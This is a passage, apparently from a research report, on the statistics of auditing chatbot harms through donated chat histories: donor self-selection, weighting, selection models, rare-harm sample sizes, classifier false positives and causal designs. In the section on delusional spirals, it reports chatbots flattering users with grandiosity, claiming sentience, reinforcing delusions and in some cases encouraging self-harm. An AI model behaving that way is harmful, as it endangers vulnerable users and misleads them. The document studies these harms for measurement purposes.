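Studies of social media show more clearly where people drop out. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked 913 German Facebook users for two small files from their accounts. 725 (79%) said they were willing, but only 345 (48% of the willing) provided usable files. The abstract gives the success rate as around one-third, a figure Zhao and colleagues repeat, but this is closer to the share of all 913 users (38%) than of those who were willing.

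Of the 41 people who explained why they hadn't donated, 83% described a technical problem. These problems can bias a study even when nobody is deliberately withholding data. People who struggle to find a downloaded file may also ask chatbots for more help with computers, so those questions would be underrepresented in the donated histories.

Keusch and colleagues found no difference between donors and non-donors in how often they said they used Facebook. But people who trusted university researchers more were more likely to agree to donate and to succeed in doing so, while people who trusted Facebook more were less likely to succeed. If the same is true of chatbots, an audit may overrepresent people who distrust the company being audited.

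Donation rates can be much lower when people have more choice and less reason to take part. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* asked 2,318 German internet users for data from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. It offered €5 for the first platform and €3 for each additional one. 12.8% donated anything, and 68% of those donors gave nothing when the researchers asked again roughly six months later.

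About 13% of the first-round donors deleted something before sharing their data. They were younger than the other donors, averaging 31 years old compared with 38, so a sample can include many young people and still lack some of their activity. They tended to delete searches, comments and the names of people they followed. No TikTok donor deleted any viewing history, probably because it consisted only of times and links, which reveal little at a glance. Chatbot histories are mostly readable text, so chatbot donors may delete more.

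### Who donated on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI provides rare evidence about who donates chatbot conversations, because it surveyed both donors and non-donors. Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey. Among those who completed it, 237 (21%) also uploaded conversations.

Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to the odds of donating when the others are held constant. The odds of donating were about 1.5 times as high for single people as for people in relationships. People who had used Character.AI for longer, or who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things, were also more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely to.

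The paper is inconsistent about how intensively donors used the service. According to the text, donors had higher interaction intensity, a measure that combines time spent with feelings of attachment. But in the regression table, the coefficient for intensity is −0.57 (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.38), and the caption states that more intensive users were less likely to donate. The text cites this table, so the text is probably wrong. A simple comparison of donors and non-donors could still show higher intensity among donors, since it would not hold other characteristics constant.

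If the table is right, the donated conversations under-represent the most attached users, whom a study of companion chatbots most needs to include. They also over-represent people with low well-being. These two errors could partly cancel out or make each other worse, depending on what the researchers measure.

### Why more donors may not help

It is tempting to think that a large enough collection would solve the problem. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an equation that shows why it may not. For any sample, chosen in any way, the error in an average is the product of three quantities:

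error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of all users who donate, σ is the standard deviation of the trait among all users (a measure of how much they differ), and ρ is the correlation between donating and having the trait. This correlation is zero if people with the trait are as likely to donate as everyone else.

Suppose a chatbot has 159.1 million users, 10% of whom have asked it about a sexual problem, and 30,000 users donate their histories. Then f, the fraction of users who donate, is about 0.00019, and √((1 − f)/f) is about 72.8. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no trait, σ, is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. If ρ, the correlation between donating and having the trait, is only 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 72.8 × 0.3, or about 2.2 percentage points, so the researchers would report about 12.2% instead of 10%.

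A random sample of 189 users would typically be about as accurate as the thirty thousand donors. But the usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be about 0.4 points, so the study would look very precise even though its interval excluded the true value.

When donors are this rare, even a correlation of 0.001 between a trait and donating matters. In the example, about 230 in every million people with the trait donate, compared with 184 in every million without it, so people with the trait are 25% more likely to donate. That difference is modest compared with the one between single and attached users of Character.AI.

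As long as people with the trait remain 25% more likely to donate, the error stays at 2.2 points whether the study has 30,000 donors or 300,000. It would also stay the same if the chatbot had a hundredth as many users, because ρ would be about ten times larger. In a study of 767 donors, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so recruiting more people would still be worthwhile. In a study of 30,000, extra donors would mostly narrow the margin of error around an estimate that is still off by 2.2 points.

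Nobody knows ρ for a real collection of chatbot histories, because calculating it requires knowing what the non-donors did. Researchers therefore can't use the equation to correct an estimate, but it shows that even slight self-selection can make one unreliable.

### What weighting can and cannot correct

Weighting makes some donors count more than others so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, but 80% of donors are. Each younger donor gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older donor gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 10% of younger users and 30% of older ones ask about medication, the share among all users is 20%. The unweighted sample would give 14%, and weighting would correct this.

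Weighting makes the result less precise because it then depends heavily on a few older donors. With these weights, 1,000 donors give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. Researchers also need to know the makeup of the population. Outsiders can't get a list of a chatbot's users, so they have to estimate the users' ages and other characteristics from a large survey.

The correction worked in this example because donors in each age group resembled other users of the same age. It fails when people with something to hide are less likely to donate. Suppose 10% of users in both age groups have asked about buying illegal drugs, and these users are half as likely as others to donate. Only about 5.3% of donors in each group will have asked such questions, and reweighting the age groups won't change that figure.

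Adding gender, education and country to the weights would help only if these characteristics were related to whether users have something to hide. Researchers can't weight directly on having something to hide because they don't know how common it is among users, which is what they are trying to find out.

Researchers can calculate how much an estimate would change if non-donors behaved differently from donors. Suppose 10% of the 767 Pennsylvania donors had done something sensitive. If the 2,117 eligible non-donors were half as likely to have done it, the share among all eligible people would be 6.3%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 17.3%. With no assumption about the non-donors, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 76%.

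Premise 5 is therefore most credible for ordinary uses that vary mainly with age, country or other characteristics researchers can measure. It is least credible for embarrassing or illegal uses, because the use itself affects whether people donate.

### Modelling the decision to donate

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for unmeasured differences with a Heckman selection model. It has two equations. The selection equation estimates each person's chance of donating, using survey answers from donors and non-donors. The outcome equation estimates the relationship of interest among donors, in this case between their conversations and their well-being, with an added correction term:

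outcome = effects of measured traits + c × λ + remaining error

λ is higher for donors who were less likely to donate. It is about 0.64 for a donor whose predicted chance of donating was 60%, and 2.06 for one whose chance was 5%. An unlikely donor probably had some strong reason that the survey missed, such as a wish to talk about a painful experience. If unlikely donors also have unexpectedly low well-being, in the model this is evidence that the unmeasured reasons for donating are related to well-being. c measures that relationship, and the model adjusts its other estimates accordingly.

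The standard model assumes that the unmeasured influences on donating and on well-being jointly follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in two variables. It also works much better with at least one variable that affects whether people donate but does not directly affect well-being. Without one, the model cannot easily separate the effect of selection from the effects of the measured traits.

The selection equation in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses length of use, age, relationship status and two gender indicators, all of which also appear in the main equation relating companion-like conversations to well-being. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check for people who didn't donate. The selection equation also leaves out interaction intensity and willingness to disclose, although both strongly predicted donation in the earlier regression.

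The attempt to address the problem was better than ignoring it, but it doesn't establish that the 237 donors could represent the other 894 people surveyed. It also doesn't address the donors' choice of which conversations to share.

A future study could create the missing variable by assigning payments at random. If researchers offered some people $5 and others $20, the larger offer should attract more donors, but it could not have affected their past conversations. Researchers would need to measure well-being before mentioning the money, in case the offer improved it.

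### What makes people more likely to donate

This design depends on payment changing people's decisions, and there is good evidence that it does. *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* reports a randomised experiment with Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, in which payment tripled the number of people donating data after 14 days. Participants donated continuing app data rather than a private history, so the effect on chatbot users could be smaller. *Determinants of willingness to donate data from social media platforms* used hypothetical requests to people in Hungary and the United States. Money increased willingness in both countries, while the effects of other features differed between them.

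*Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* found that hypothetical requests tend to overstate how generous people are with their data. In Keusch and colleagues' study, 79% were willing to donate, but the share fell to 38% once people had to deliver a file.

Persuasive appeals have raised donation rates less than payments have. Keusch and colleagues told half of their participants that donated data would make their survey answers more valuable, and the other half that the answers would be less valuable without it. The wording made no difference. *Frame and Motivate*, an experiment with more than 2,000 users of YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn in Germany, compared appeals to the public good with appeals to personal benefit, and neither raised donation rates. But describing the study as data donation from the start, rather than as a web survey, led more people to begin it.

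Many people report technical trouble with donating, but practical help may not keep them from dropping out. Hase and Haim tested face-to-face support, a personalised incentive and an appeal to the social value of the data in experiments with 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel. None of them effectively reduced dropout or the differences between donors and non-donors. Making the export easier might work better than helping people through a difficult one. New York University researchers reported in Tech Policy Press that people give a Twitter username more readily than they follow instructions to download a file, and argued that lower barriers produce better samples.

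A higher donation rate makes a sample more representative only if the additional donors resemble the people who were missing. A larger payment might bring in busy people who would ignore $5, or it might mainly attract people who need the money. Randomly offering people either $5 or $20 would also help test this. If histories from the $20 group contained more sensitive conversations, that would suggest that the $5 offer had failed to attract some of the people who have them.

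### Recruiting from a probability panel

In most donation studies, researchers recruit volunteers and then try to work out whom they represent. A probability panel starts instead with a random sample of the population. The company running it usually draws home addresses from a list covering nearly the whole country and invites the people who live there, so the sample doesn't depend on who looks for paid surveys.

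The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used such a panel in its 2025 study of Google's AI summaries, the generated answers that appear above some search results. It analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of these, 58% made at least one Google search that produced a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Searches that produce summaries may differ from other searches, so the summaries did not necessarily cause the gap. But the 58% figure is a much better estimate of how many Americans saw summaries than one based on volunteers from a crowdsourcing site would be.

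Panel members can still decline the invitation or refuse to share their browsing, so self-selection remains. But the company already has survey answers from members who refuse to share data, so researchers can compare them with the donors on dozens of characteristics, including politics and health if earlier surveys covered them, and adjust the weights for any differences. Pew's method also recorded people who knew that software was tracking them, which brings back the observer effect.

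Researchers could avoid that effect by asking panel members for existing chatbot histories. Suppose they invited 5,000 members, half of whom used a chatbot. If 12.8% of the users donated, as in the German social media study, they would have 320 histories. At the Pennsylvania rate of 27%, they would have 675. With either number, they could estimate the share of users who use a chatbot for a particular common purpose to within four to six percentage points, before allowing for self-selection and weighting.

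## Why rare harms are hard to count

Researchers can use a few hundred donated chat histories to estimate, to within a few percentage points, how common an ordinary use of a chatbot is. But many of the harms that most worry parents and legislators may affect only one user in several hundred, and a sample of that size is too small to measure them. The best-known figures on such harms come from OpenAI, and outsiders would like to check them.

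### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
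| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The ABC7 News headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* describes a larger group than OpenAI measured, because people also talk about suicide when they are bereaved, worried about a friend or writing a novel.

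To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. It warns that the results "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It did not publish the number of conversations it examined, the system's error rates or a margin of error. It also did not say whether 0.15% is the share of users flagged or an estimate corrected for false alarms, and the two could differ greatly.

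The two figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, also use different definitions. If all the counted messages came from those users, and they wrote an average number of messages, a third of their messages would be about suicide. More likely, the looser definition used for messages includes many other people, or people in crisis write much more than average.

An auditor would need OpenAI's definitions to repeat the count. Even for the much broader category of using AI for mental health, reports range from 3% to 70% of AI users, partly because researchers lack standard definitions (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*). The paper's own estimate is 27%.

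OpenAI has since written about the subject without updating the rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new figure for the proportion of them in distress. Other researchers have therefore had to build on the October figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) extends them to other companies' chatbots and warns that errors in this extrapolation matter more as OpenAI's share of users falls.

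### How many donors a check would need

Suppose that donors were a random sample of the people who used ChatGPT in one particular week, and that researchers could recognise every case. If the true rate is p, the chance that n donors include no case at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects 0.15% of users, a study of 300 donors has a 64% chance of finding no cases. Finding one case would give a rate of 0.33%, more than twice the true rate, so a study of this size can't produce an estimate close to 0.15%.

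Finding no cases among 300 donors wouldn't show that the harm is as rare as OpenAI estimates. If the true rate were 1%, nearly seven times OpenAI's figure, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none, so the usual 95% standard rules out only rates above about 1%. A small study could still reveal a large underestimate. If 2% of users showed these signs each week, only about one in 400 such studies would find no cases.

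To estimate the rate to within half of its true value, with 95% confidence, researchers would need:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.5²)

For a rate of 0.15%, this comes to about 10,200 donors, of whom around 15 would be cases. If 27% of those asked agreed to donate, as in the Pennsylvania study of Prolific workers, researchers would have to ask about 38,000 eligible people. Paying each donor $7, as Karnam and colleagues did for a survey and a set of conversations, would cost about $71,000. A government or a large foundation could afford that, but it would get only a rough estimate of one rate in one week.

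Researchers could reduce the number of donations they need by asking a short screening question first. Suppose 5% of users report a recent crisis, and that this group contains 80% of the cases. The rate within the group would be 2.4%, which researchers could estimate to within half its value with about 625 donors. But they would have to survey about 46,000 people to find those donors, and the study would miss anyone who hid a crisis from the survey.

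### Why long histories help less than they seem to

Donors each supply far more than one week of conversations. The 300 people who donated to Karnam and colleagues gave histories covering 714 days on average, or about 102 weeks. Together, these histories contain up to 30,600 weeks of use, three times the 10,200 that the formula requires.

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but weeks from the same person are not. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% is compatible with either a new random group each week or the same people every week. If the group were new each week, about 14% of users would show signs at some point in 102 weeks, and 300 donors would include about 43 of them. If it were the same people every week, only 0.15% of users would ever show signs, and 300 donors would probably include none.

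The truth is probably in between. Suppose each affected person shows signs in 10 of the 102 weeks. Then about 1.5% of users are affected at some point, and 300 donors would include four or five of them. Researchers would expect to find about 46 weeks with signs, but one more or one fewer affected donor would change that total by ten. Statisticians calculate how much information such data contain as follows:

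effective weeks = total weeks / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of weeks per person and r is the correlation between any two weeks from the same person. In this example m is 102 and r is about 0.09, so the 30,600 weeks provide only as much information as about 3,100 independent weeks. They would provide as much as 10,200 independent weeks only if r were about 0.02 or less.

Distress seems to recur in the same people. Sehgal and colleagues' study of depression symptoms looked at donors who had been active for at least six months. Those with at least moderate symptoms had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations.

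Long chat histories can reveal signs of risk that a single week of chats would miss. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that these signs can be spread over several chats that each look harmless alone. A researcher with the whole history can read them together. Old histories may also cover a period when nobody was counting such harms. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

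### When most of the flags are false

Nobody can read 10,200 complete histories, so a classifier would have to search them. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be very good by the standards of this field. Applied to 100,000 users, of whom 0.15% are true cases, it would give these results:

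| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| All users | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are true cases. A researcher who counted every flag as a case would report a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease so rare that even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones.

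Existing classifiers are often less accurate than this. A study summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, searched WildChat for conversations about mental health using a classifier with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Two-thirds of its flags were correct in the test, where such conversations were fairly common. If it searched for something present in 0.15% of conversations, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

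Errors on single messages also add up. People who donated their data to Karnam and colleagues averaged about 27 turns a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user message in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.27% of those users every week, nearly twice the rate the researchers were trying to measure.

Inferring someone's condition from how they generally write works even worse. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict which donors had at least moderate depression symptoms from their language. About 34% of the people their best model identified had such symptoms, compared with 25% of all donors, and the model missed half of the donors who had them. The researchers concluded that the model was not good enough for screening.

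### Correcting the count

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can work backwards from the share of users it flags. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%, which is correct. But the formula takes the difference between two small, nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity can make the answer badly wrong. The next table applies the formula to the same flags, assuming different specificities.

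| Specificity the researchers assume | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.8% | −0.07% |
| 99.0% (the true value) | 0.15% |
| 99.2% | 0.37% |

The number of users in distress can't be negative, and researchers would have trouble telling these three specificities apart. If they checked 1,000 unaffected users by hand and found ten false alarms, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere between 98.2% and 99.5%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%. Estimating it to within 0.075 percentage points, half of 0.15%, would require checking roughly 85,000 unaffected users. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts could do that, but a donation study would not have enough donors.

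Sensitivity matters less. If it were 80% rather than 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

The better remedy for a donation study is to have people read every flagged conversation. The classifier would flag about 116 of 10,200 donors, a manageable number. Careful readers could remove most of the false alarms, but they would not find the one or two cases the classifier had missed.

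### Asking for histories from people who were harmed

Researchers studying a rare harm can instead look for people who have experienced it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which examines delusional "spirals", long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build on beliefs that have lost touch with reality. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it.

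Some donors answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit support community for people harmed by chatbots, which removed identifying details before passing on the logs. Journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated, and those investigations partly confirmed that the events were real. Most donation studies lack such confirmation.

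The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message on each code, using the three preceding messages as context.

Gemini marked 49 of 280 randomly chosen test messages as positive, but human raters agreed with only 19 of those labels. Two researchers therefore read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. Most of the suicide flags were correct partly because the researchers had set a strict threshold, and partly because suicidal thoughts were much more common in these logs than they would be among ordinary users.

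The study describes the conversations in detail that no company usage report offers:

- Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.
- After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.
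- After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

The results on violence are less clear. The paper's main text says that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases, but its introduction and a chart put the figure at a third. The chart also shows chatbots discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases, so the main text probably gives that figure by mistake.

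None of these percentages describes ChatGPT users in general, or even harmed users in general. One person wrote or received 31% of the messages, so that person's habits strongly affect any total. The study also included only users whose logs showed evidence of delusions.

The study also can't show how common delusional spirals are. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people had experienced one and how many had used the chatbots over the same period. The nineteen volunteers could have come from a thousand cases worldwide or a million. If a donation campaign collected ten times as many logs next year, the harm might have spread, or more people might have heard of the campaign. Moore and colleagues say their sample isn't representative, and they ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful incidents so that others can study the scale.

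Even so, the seven replies on self-harm would disprove any claim that a chatbot never encourages or facilitates self-harm, regardless of how the researchers recruited their donors. The codes can also help researchers design a count, because reading real cases gives them a better idea of what to search for.

Some of the behaviour may have changed since. Of the chats in which Moore and colleagues could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o. In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. But Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so its percentages don't show how many real users a chatbot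 has harmed.

### People who cannot or will not donate

Both designs depend on people being able and willing to hand over their histories. Donation studies reach people with poor mental health, and a quarter of the donors in Sehgal and colleagues' study had at least moderate depression symptoms. But the study's questionnaire, the PHQ-8, leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts that a longer version includes, so it can't show whether people planning suicide took part.

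Someone in crisis is unlikely to sign up for a paid study and wait for a data export. Suppose users showing signs of suicidal planning are half as likely to donate as everyone else. The rate among donors would fall from 0.15% to about 0.075%, and the chance of seeing no case among 300 donors would rise from 64% to 80%. Meng's identity implies that recruiting more donors would not remove this error.

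People caught up in a delusion may not think anything has gone wrong. Moore and colleagues could recruit only people who had come to see their experience as harmful, or whose families had, so their study may miss delusional spirals still going on. It would also miss people too ashamed to let a stranger read what they wrote.

Minors are almost entirely absent from the donated data. The youngest age group among the donors to Karnam and colleagues was 18 to 24, and the four donors to Moore and colleagues who gave their age were all at least 30. Researchers can't use a sample of adults to check a figure that covers all users. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use only in October 2026. The company may not know which of its users are minors. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know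 about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Logged-out conversations would also be missing from an export, since they don't belong to an account.

Users who suffer the worst outcomes may die and be unable to donate their logs. One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and the researchers could read that log only because someone else shared it. A relative or friend can share a log only if they know it exists and can open it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. When people like her die, those closest to them may have no reason to look for a chat history.

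## Whether donated records can show effects on people

A chat history can show that someone grew more distressed while using a chatbot, but not whether they would have grown more distressed anyway. The effect of a product on a person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the product, or with another version of it. Nobody can observe both for the same person over the same months, so researchers compare people who use the product with people who don't. That comparison mixes two things:

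difference between users and non-users = average effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose users of a companion chatbot average 4.3 on a well-being scale and non-users average 4.8. If the users would have averaged 4.1 without the chatbot, it raised their average by 0.2 points, even though they are still half a point below non-users.

Donated chat histories can show some changes, such as growth in requests for a chatbot to make personal decisions, but they usually don't show outcomes such as how well people sleep, how often they see friends or how well they do their jobs. To study these outcomes, researchers need a linked record, which joins a donated history to other data on the same person, such as a survey or a work record. Even with a linked record, researchers still don't know what would have happened without the product.

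### Depression symptoms and ChatGPT use

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues linked 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 donors to a questionnaire about depression symptoms in the previous two weeks. Of the donors, 195 had at least moderate symptoms. Conversations about mental health made up 5.7% of the average history in this group and 3.1% among the other donors. The group with more symptoms also had a larger share of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% compared with 9.7%).

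People with depression may turn to ChatGPT for help, or going over their problems with it may make their symptoms worse. Insomnia or isolation could also cause both the symptoms and the late-night chats. The gap was similar when the researchers looked only at the 90 days before the survey (6.5% versus 3.2%), but the symptoms could have begun before then. The researchers also couldn't tell whether donors were talking to ChatGPT instead of a friend or therapist, or in addition to one.

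The study's other main result is that, in conversations about physical or mental health, ChatGPT suggested seeing a professional at almost the same rate for donors with more symptoms (16.9%) as for the others (16.0%). But the donors with more symptoms sought support in 19.8% of these conversations, compared with 12.5% for the others. The researchers see this as a possible gap in how ChatGPT responds to need.

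The evidence for that gap is weaker than the two nearly equal percentages suggest. After adjusting for topic, model and other differences, the researchers estimated that the referral rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for donors with more symptoms. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to about five points, so a modest difference remains possible. A language model labelled the referrals, and the researchers did not validate its labels. Neither record shows whether anyone followed a referral, so the study can't show how the referrals affected the people who received them.

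### Companion chatbots and well-being

Zhang and colleagues linked 4,664 donated Character.AI conversations, containing 464,687 messages, to a survey that measured well-being with six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. They measured companion use in three ways and estimated how each measure was related to well-being, holding intensity of use constant.

| Measure of companion use | People in the analysis | Coefficient |
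|---|---|---|
| Named companionship as their main purpose | 1,131 surveyed | −0.48 |
| Described the chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 1,131 surveyed | −0.32 |
| Share of donated conversations that were companion-like | 237 donors | −0.27 |

A negative coefficient means companion use went with lower well-being. The third coefficient does not necessarily show a weaker relationship than the others, because it is based on a share of conversations rather than a yes-or-no label. People whose donated chats were more companion-like also reported lower well-being, which helps rule out one explanation of the survey results, that unhappy people merely describe their chatbot use differently.

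The direction of causation remains unclear. Chatbots may lower well-being by replacing better company, or unhappy people may turn to chatbots for companionship. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. A bereavement or divorce could also both lower someone's well-being and lead them to a chatbot.

Self-reported companion use was more strongly associated with lower well-being among people who used the chatbots more intensively. This could be because heavier use does more harm or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because people with lower well-being both seek companionship and use chatbots more. Across the whole survey, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. The donated histories showed no reliable relationship between intensity of use and well-being.

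### AI help with paid research tasks

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues linked workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific work records instead of using a questionnaire. Workers had sent ChatGPT messages during 12,564 of the 712,930 submissions, and a classifier flagged 1.0% of all submissions as using content from ChatGPT in an answer. Of the 408 workers, 21 (5%) made 64% of the flagged submissions. Without those 21 workers, the rate would have been 0.4%.

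This study has the strongest measurement of the three linked studies. Earlier estimates of AI help in online research, which ranged from 0% to 35%, came from workers' own reports or from detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text and often give conflicting results. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues could see what a worker asked, what ChatGPT replied and which task was open at the time.

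The design also limits how much classifier errors could distort the result. The lead author checked 100 submissions and agreed with the classifier on 88. But even if ChatGPT had helped with every submission that had an overlapping message, the rate would have been only 1.76%. This upper limit covers only the ChatGPT use visible in the donated histories. The study also did not need a comparison group, because it measured how often ChatGPT helped with submissions rather than what would have happened otherwise.

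Asking what effect the AI help had raises causal questions again. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions with AI help and 99.7% of those without it. These rates don't show that the help left the quality of the answers unchanged, because researchers approve nearly everything, which makes approval a weak measure of quality. In 60 of the paid submissions with AI help, the worker's ChatGPT messages included instructions forbidding AI help.

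Workers used ChatGPT more on longer and better-paid tasks, so assisted and unassisted submissions also differed in task length and pay. People who used ChatGPT more in general were more likely to use it on Prolific. They may have carried a habit from the rest of their lives into paid work, or they may always have looked for shortcuts. To learn how AI changed the answers, researchers would need to give a random group of workers access to it and compare their submissions with those of workers without access.

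### Surveying the same people again

Researchers can try to establish the order of events by surveying people more than once. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who reported intensive chatbot use in the first survey tended to report it again in the second, and intensive use in the second survey was associated with lower well-being. But use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, after the researchers accounted for well-being in the first survey and use in the second.

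The paper argues that lasting chatbot use lowers well-being by displacing time with other people. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives a very small indirect association of roughly −0.02.

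The timing of the measurements also weakens the argument. The figures for intensity of use, time with other people and well-being in this calculation all come from the second survey, and the first didn't ask about time with other people. If people's moods fell halfway through the year, and they withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot, the results would look much the same.

Donated histories could show how people used chatbots between surveys. Researchers could ask people about their mood and social life every month, then request a single export at the end of the year. Because the export would date every conversation, researchers could check whether chatbot use rose before or after people began seeing less of their friends. This would not rule out a third cause, such as losing a job, unless the surveys asked about it.

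Researchers who rely on repeated surveys can also mistake a natural recovery for an effect of the product. People who join a study at an unusually bad time tend to have more typical scores later, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If researchers recruited only lonely people and gave them a chatbot, many would probably feel less lonely a month later even if the chatbot did nothing.

### Changes that users did not choose

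When an outside event changes some people's access to a product, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, researchers have a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT this way, comparing software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal on measures such as productivity and learning new skills. A comparison between whole countries includes developers who never used ChatGPT, which dilutes any effect. Donated histories could identify the developers who had relied on it.

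In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, which affected people who kept using the same product. *The GPT-4o Shock* treated this as a natural experiment and found language suggesting emotional attachment in 78.4% of the Japanese posts it examined and 38.2% of the English ones. But people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it, and a post written after the change doesn't show how its author felt before.

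Researchers could use ChatGPT exports to separate donors who had relied on GPT-4o from those who had barely used it. If the first group's well-being fell more after the switch away from GPT-4o, the loss of the model would be a plausible cause. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that a backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily as the default for paying users. Researchers could also compare paying users with free users, although they probably differ in other ways.

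It is hard to find out how people were doing before a model changed. Donors can hand over their old conversations afterwards, but they can't reliably report how lonely they felt a year ago. Records that accumulate automatically avoid this problem. The Prolific records went back to December 2022, so researchers could use them to see whether people completed more or fewer tasks after a model changed. To measure outcomes such as loneliness, researchers would need to start surveying a panel before the next change.

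### Paying people to stop

Random assignment deals with the problem more directly. If a coin toss decides who uses a product, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, without any AI company's help, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

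Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A change of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change reliably. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

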